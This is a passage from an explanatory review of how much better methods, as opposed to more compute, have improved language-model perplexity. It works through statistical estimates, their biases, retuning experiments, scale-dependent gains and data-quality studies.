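Both versions extrapolate the trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimate a gain of about 22,000-fold, meaning that better methods would have improved performance over those nine years as much as 22,000 times more compute. This is equivalent to the gain doubling every 7.5 months. The estimate is very uncertain because any error in the doubling time compounds over nine years. The preprint's 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months implies a gain of anywhere from about 190-fold to 17 million-fold.

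No comparison in the dataset shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, because few early researchers trained language models with very large amounts of compute. They also warn that some methods help only at certain model sizes. An LSTM can be more efficient than a transformer when both are small, so multiplying yearly gains together may give a saving that nobody could achieve at any one size.

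They estimate that physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain from better methods gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of that increase came from physical compute and 42% from methods. The million-fold figure is high, though. It is based on a doubling time of about six months, which over nine years would give only 260,000-fold growth and a split of about 56% to 44%.

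A second calculation, using Shapley values, gives compute a larger share of the improvement. Shapley values average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Ho and colleagues summarise the results as 60–95% from scaling up models and data and 5–40% from better methods. In the preprint, methods account for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 5% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2. Compute grew faster in the later period, so the falling share doesn't show that progress in methods slowed, and the researchers found no clear slowdown after the transformer's arrival.

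"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates the transformer's contribution by including an extra multiplier for transformers in its equation. In the NeurIPS version, this multiplier lowers the loss by 5.4%. At the scale of the largest recent models, that is equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

### Differences in evaluation

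The estimate would be wrong if later papers had simply tested their models in more favourable ways. Ho and colleagues checked for this by adding a term for vocabulary size, and they varied several other choices too. The preprint's results are:

| Variation | Median doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Ten best-performing models combined | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
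| Adjusted for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| E estimated instead of set to zero | 8.8 | 4.2 to 18.7 |
| All models from each paper, allowing for correlation | 8.1 | 2.9 to 13.8 |
| Counting repeated passes over the training text | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |
| The same, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 |
| Models other than transformers | 8.8 | −30.6 to 34.8 |

Most of the medians are close together. The vocabulary test is fairly weak, however, because most models tested on the same benchmark use a vocabulary of about the same size, and the equation already has separate constants for each benchmark, so the extra term has little left to explain. The last row, which excludes transformers, rests on so little data that its interval includes negative doubling times, which would mean that methods were getting worse.

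Longer context could matter more, since its yearly effect on loss may be 10% to 60% as large as that of algorithmic progress. If the measured progress includes that gain, removing it would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to between 9.3 and 21 months.

Their general reply is that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, which is too much for year-to-year changes in testing to explain. This is convincing for any single difference in testing. If every model had switched from words to subwords at some point in a decade, and the switch had lowered its reported perplexity by 30%, that would explain about a third of the fall in loss that 10% a year produces over ten years. Many models never switched, so the actual share would be smaller. But several differences that all favoured later models could together account for a substantial part of the estimate.

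Another problem is that the equation counts better training text as algorithmic progress. Based on a small-scale experiment, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, attribute a 12-fold efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025 to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models.

### Selection bias

All the variations in the table assume that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so every lab has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, calls this hard to believe if taken literally. In reality, some labs are ahead of others, and a lab probably decides how much compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments.

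Whitfill shows the consequence in a simplified case with an unlimited model and E equal to zero. Let ε be how far a lab's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that date. Then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

The researcher can't observe ε, so the fit omits it. If labs with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes part of the methods' effect to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and since the rate of progress is β_year/β, progress looks slower than it was. The bias reverses if labs with better methods use less data, perhaps because they can already beat their competitors without it.

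Whitfill can't tell from theory which way the bias goes, so he comparesestimates of β. Experiments that hold methods fixed and change only the scale give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes estimated progress about nine times slower and lengthens the doubling time for effective data from nine months to seven years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two estimates could differ for many reasons besides selection.

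Whitfill's simulation, which used the study's dates and dataset sizes, shows that the bias can be large in either direction. The true growth rate of data efficiency was set at 45% a year. With a correlation of 0.5 between methods and data, the estimated rate was 16.5%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it was 93%. The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed labs differ.

Selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap in β. By Whitfill's formula, a model with ten times the data of another from the same date would typically need to have used methods about one-eighth as efficient. Differences between labs are probably not that lopsided. Training on a benchmark's own text may have produced a milder version of the same pattern, because that text is unusually useful for the test. GPT-2 trained on vastly more text than the AWD-LSTM, but its perplexity on Penn Treebank was only 38% lower.

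Ho and colleagues had noticed the low exponents and attributed them to the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² floating-point operations. Within that range, the Chinchilla law and an earlier scaling law with much smaller exponents have similar slopes, so they are hard to tell apart from the data.

Setting E to zero may also contribute to the gap. The experimental 0.37 describes how quickly loss approaches a floor, and a curve that levels off above zero seems to need a small exponent if fitted without a floor. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because the exponents barely changed when they estimated E. But their estimate of E for WikiText-103 was zero, so estimating it could not have changed the exponents much. If the missing floor explains part of the gap, selection explains less of it and the ninefold correction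 is too large.

In his newsletter post, Ho accepted that Whitfill's point was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", but he still raised his best guess for the rate of progress to about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the new guess also includes later training, so the two figures don't estimate the same quantity. He relied partly on newer studies that measure capabilities more broadly and partly on the agreement among different approaches that progress is rapid. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies he compares all use observational data and could share the same bias. Epoch AI now lists the 2024 study's result as threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64.

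Ho also doubts that a steady stream of new algorithms produced such large gains. He suspects that much of the improvement came from better data and a few methods whose benefits grow with scale. He cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues as evidence that such methods may have contributed.

### Loss on private code

A single lab can avoid many of the problems of published scores by testing all its models on the same private text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released scores of this kind for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on held-out code from its own codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress and use it to inform safety standards.

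METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity (the cross-entropy loss) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. These rates include gains from extra compute, so they aren't comparable with Ho and colleagues' 10%, which was for better methods alone.

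*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a 2026 post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. This slow period makes the later fall look steeper. The post adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) at GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced fewer, longer tokens, the higher loss per token would have hidden some of the earlier progress. The held-out set is also small, but according to the post the acceleration is probably not an artefact.

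*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the sudden change, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and in 2026 could apply the accumulated research and unused computing capacity in quick succession. If so, much of the acceleration was delayed progress, and the recent rate may not last. The loss curve alone isn't enough to test this explanation, because it doesn't separate the effects of compute and methods.

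Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants, so a limit on loss could push labs to rely more on that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

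Capability has also improved without a fall in perplexity among open-weight models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose, at 52% of the rate for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%).

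## Controlled tests of how much better methods contributed

A published perplexity depends on both a model's design and how carefully researchers tuned it, and the statistical estimates can't separate the two effects. Controlled experiments can at least partly separate them. In these experiments, researchers train old and new models themselves, on the same text and under the same conditions, and measure how much of the perplexity gap remains.

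### Tuning and weak baselines

Before training a model, researchers choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the amount of dropout. A poor choice can raise perplexity by more than a new design lowers it. People who invent a design usually try many settings, then compare their best result with an older paper's score or with a baseline trained with default settings, so part of the new model's lead comes from the extra tuning.

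Poorly tuned baselines can still exaggerate the gains from new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Earlier papers had reported that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives and found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends giving each optimizer a comparable tuning budget.

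### Retuning the LSTM

By early 2017, two newer designs had overtaken the LSTM on Penn Treebank. One was the recurrent highway network, which updates its internal state several times per word. The other was a recurrent cell that Google researchers found by automatically searching through thousands of candidates. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retrained both alongside LSTMs in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*.

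The models were compared at equal sizes, either 10 million or 24 million parameters. An automated tuner chose the learning rate, the weight decay, several kinds of dropout and the split of parameters between word representations and recurrent layers. After each trial, it used the results so far to pick promising settings for the next. It needed about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM, whereas testing every combination of five values for each of six settings would have taken 15,625.

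| Model | Penn Treebank, earlier papers | Penn Treebank, 10M | Penn Treebank, 24M | WikiText-2, 10M | WikiText-2, 24M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (best depth) | 69.0 (28M) | 59.6 | 58.3 | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24M) | 63.5 | 62.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 |
| Cell found by search | 64.0 (25M) | 62.7 | 59.7 | 75.9 | 69.8 |

In the earlier papers, the highway network beat an LSTM of similar size by 3.6 points, but it lost by 3.9 after Melis and colleagues retuned both models. Retuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points and the highway network by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues think this is most likely because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, though they couldn't rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. They also tried the LSTM at three depths and each rival at only one, which gave the LSTM a clear advantage.

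The perplexity of 58.3 also depended on a small change to the LSTM that bounds the values in its memory cells. With ordinary gates, the same four-layer network scored 61.3. But a one-layer LSTM with ordinary gates and 10 million parameters scored 58.9, which beat both newer designs at either size.

On WikiText-2, settings mattered as much as architecture. Earlier papers had reused settings tuned for Penn Treebank, and a 24-million-parameter LSTM with such settings had a perplexity of 76.3. Tuning the LSTM on WikiText-2 lowered this to 65.9, a bigger difference than that between the LSTM and the highway network.

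To estimate noise, Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting points. Scores varied by roughly 0.4 points on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. They varied almost as much when the models were retrained from the same starting point, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can change the rounding. The researchers concluded that a gap of 1.0 is statistically robust for models trained this way. By that standard, the cell found by search (59.7) and a one-layer LSTM of the same size (59.5) are tied on Penn Treebank.

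### Gains from regularisation

Another team independently reached almost the same result, choosing hyperparameters by trial and error instead of with an automated tuner. Their model, the AWD-LSTM, scored 57.3 on Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2. They also ran ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to measure what it contributes. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* reports that perplexity on Penn Treebank rose to 68.9 without dropout on the recurrent weights and to 63.7 with a simpler optimizer.

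Much of the improvement in LSTMs after 2014 came from regularisation and training rather than from new recurrent cells. This is still algorithmic progress, because it lowers perplexity without a larger training run. But Ho and colleagues calculate compute from the final model's size and training data, which leaves out tuning runs. Under their equation, the benefit of 1,500 tuning runs would count entirely as better methods.

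Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018), in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, applied the same approach to WikiText-103. They replaced the LSTM with a quasi-recurrent network, which does most of its computation in parallel and trained about three times as fast. It reached a perplexity of 33.0 in 12 hours on one GPU, compared with 37.2 for the gated convolutional network on four GPUs.

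They also trained 200 models with random hyperparameters on WikiText-2 and found that dropout settings affected perplexity more than the number or size of the layers. The ranges they sampled exaggerate this difference, because dropout could be anywhere from 0 to 1, which includes settings that delete nearly everything, while layer sizes ran only from 100 to 500.

### A model from 2003

*Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (Sun and Iyyer, 2021) updated a design that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003. The 2003 design joins the representations of the previous five words and passes them through a single layer to predict the next word. It had a perplexity of 216.0 on WikiText-103's validation text, or 128.2 when Sun and Iyyer enlarged it to 221 million parameters.

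The updated version of the 2003 model had 16 layers, a longer window, current training techniques and a rough summary of the text before the window. With 148 million parameters it reached a perplexity of 31.7, while a transformer of the same size reached 25.0. Measured in loss, the update closed 89% of the gap between the 2003 model and the transformer. The summary of earlier text was a new part of the design, and without it the model reached 41.9, closing 76% of the gap.

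The comparison does not completely separate old ideas from new ones, because the update used later inventions such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers. But these techniques help many kinds of network, not just transformers.

### What survived retuning

The transformer's advantage depends on how much context it has. When Sun and Iyyer restricted both models to fewer than 20 preceding tokens, the updated 2003 model predicted better. With more context, the 2003 model's perplexity levelled off at around 40, while the transformer's kept falling. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) similarly reports that LSTMs trained on the same data as transformers predicted tokens near the start of the context equally well but fell behind on later ones.

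Neural networks also continued to outperform n-gram models. In *Progress and Tradeoffs in Neural Language Models*, Tang and Lin (2018) trained a 5-gram model and a quasi-recurrent network. The 5-gram model had a perplexity of 141.5 on Penn Treebank, compared with 56.8 for the neural network. On WikiText-103, the perplexities were 152.7 and 32.8. An n-gram model has few settings to tune, so better tuning could hardly close gaps this large.

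### Converting the gains into compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute new methods save, which a difference in perplexity doesn't directly show. They used compute-equivalent gains, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a new method. They reverted one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. That is a perplexity of 200 per subword token, so these were very weak models.

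Most of the gains were small. Normalising (rescaling) the internal values before each layer instead of after it produced a gain of 1.87. Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent word order, gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Different learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%.

The combined gains were also smaller than the separate estimates predict. Multiplying the estimates for four post-2017 changes gives a 3.55-fold gain, but reverting all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the estimates gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

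Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse in a modern model than it did alongside the components it was designed for. In an extreme case from Sun and Iyyer's ablations, removing residual connections from their 16-layer model raised its perplexity to 660, three times that of the 2003 original. The original had no residual connections either, but it was too shallow to need them.

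The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. Curves fitted across many model sizes gave the combined gains of 1.33 and 7.9, but individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9.

Gundlach and colleagues then took rough estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total of about 76. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times as large.

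### Gains that grow with compute

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached with a given amount of compute:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), and 1.9 is the assumed minimum loss.

| Model | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
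| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the gain from the newer components changes little with scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. Setting its loss equal to the modern transformer's and solving for compute gives

C_LSTM / C_transformer = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × C_transformer^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The last exponent is about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 20 for 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading 2023 model, they get 3,360. (The rounded values in the table give about 3,600.)

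They divide the 3,360 into three factors: 352 for replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7 for splitting compute better between parameters and data, and 2.6 for the newer components. The better split comes from the Chinchilla study. An earlier rule, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had led developers to make their models too large and train them on too little text.

The gains from the transformer and the better split both grow with compute, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale (ln 1,309 / ln 3,360). The 3.7 figure for the split was calculated from Chinchilla's published equation rather than measured.

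Some gains shrink as models grow. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the best optimizers' advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Other methods have little effect until models are large. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory and so matters most for large models.

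### Why the reference model matters

If gains depend on compute, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a lab trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and never changes its methods. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows. The gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2, so progress relative to them is zero.

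This could explain part of Ho and colleagues' estimate. In their equation, efficiency can improve with the date but not with compute. Because compute also grew each year, the rising benefit of a single invention from 2017 would look like steady progress from new methods.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the figures to show how much this matters. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold for developers who kept increasing their compute, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that smaller gain came from replacing LSTMs.

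The zero rate in the mixture-of-experts example may be too low. Forethought cites two studies in which these models' advantage over ordinary transformers also grew with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If so, the rate of progress relative to ordinary transformers was above zero but still depended on larger training runs.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

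The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is 130,000 times larger than 10¹⁷ FLOP, a level within the tested range. Extrapolating that far makes the estimated total gain very sensitive to small errors in the exponents. When the researchers changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% either way, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000, so the experiments don't refute it. An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at 6,930, about twice the current figure.

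The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the estimate. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates in short training runs at 11 sizes, then fitted a trend to set the rate at other sizes. They took most of the LSTM's other settings from Melis and colleagues, who had tuned them for much smaller datasets. They checked that dropout and a second layer made their LSTMs worse. But if the remaining settings suited large LSTMs less well than small ones, the LSTM's curve would be too flat and the transformer's extrapolated advantage too big. The researchers acknowledge that more tuning at every scale might improve the LSTM's exponent.

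Two other choices could bias the comparison in opposite directions. All the models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which limited how much the transformer could benefit from long contexts. The LSTM's training updates covered only 32 tokens at a time, which may have stopped it from learning longer patterns. Merity and colleagues had used 140 tokens for their quasi-recurrent network.

Gundlach and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other fields. Transformers also had a steeper exponent than LSTMs in a study of speech models, but architecture made little difference in a study of translation. Their finding that transformers have a steeper exponent is more secure than their estimate of how much steeper it is, since the experiments on context also found that transformers make better use of additional text.

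### Data and model recipes

None of these experiments tested better training data. Perplexity is poorly suited to comparing datasets because a model trained on text similar to the test text has an advantage. In September 2026, Patel and Han avoided this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on every combination. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a small collection of web pages, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

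Patel and Han measured gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from models by comparing the newest dataset and recipe with the oldest at 10¹⁹ FLOP. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding the separate effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The compute gains overlapped considerably, though. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but the joint gain they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years.

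The 3.7-fold gain is consistent with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found for changes made after the transformer. But both experiments used small models, so they would not show improvements that help mainly at larger scales or with longer contexts. Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. The 12.0 figure might not carry over to perplexity, because developers of recent datasets often select text that improves benchmark scores. In the same experiment, the Pile, a broad mixture that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is partly because such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.
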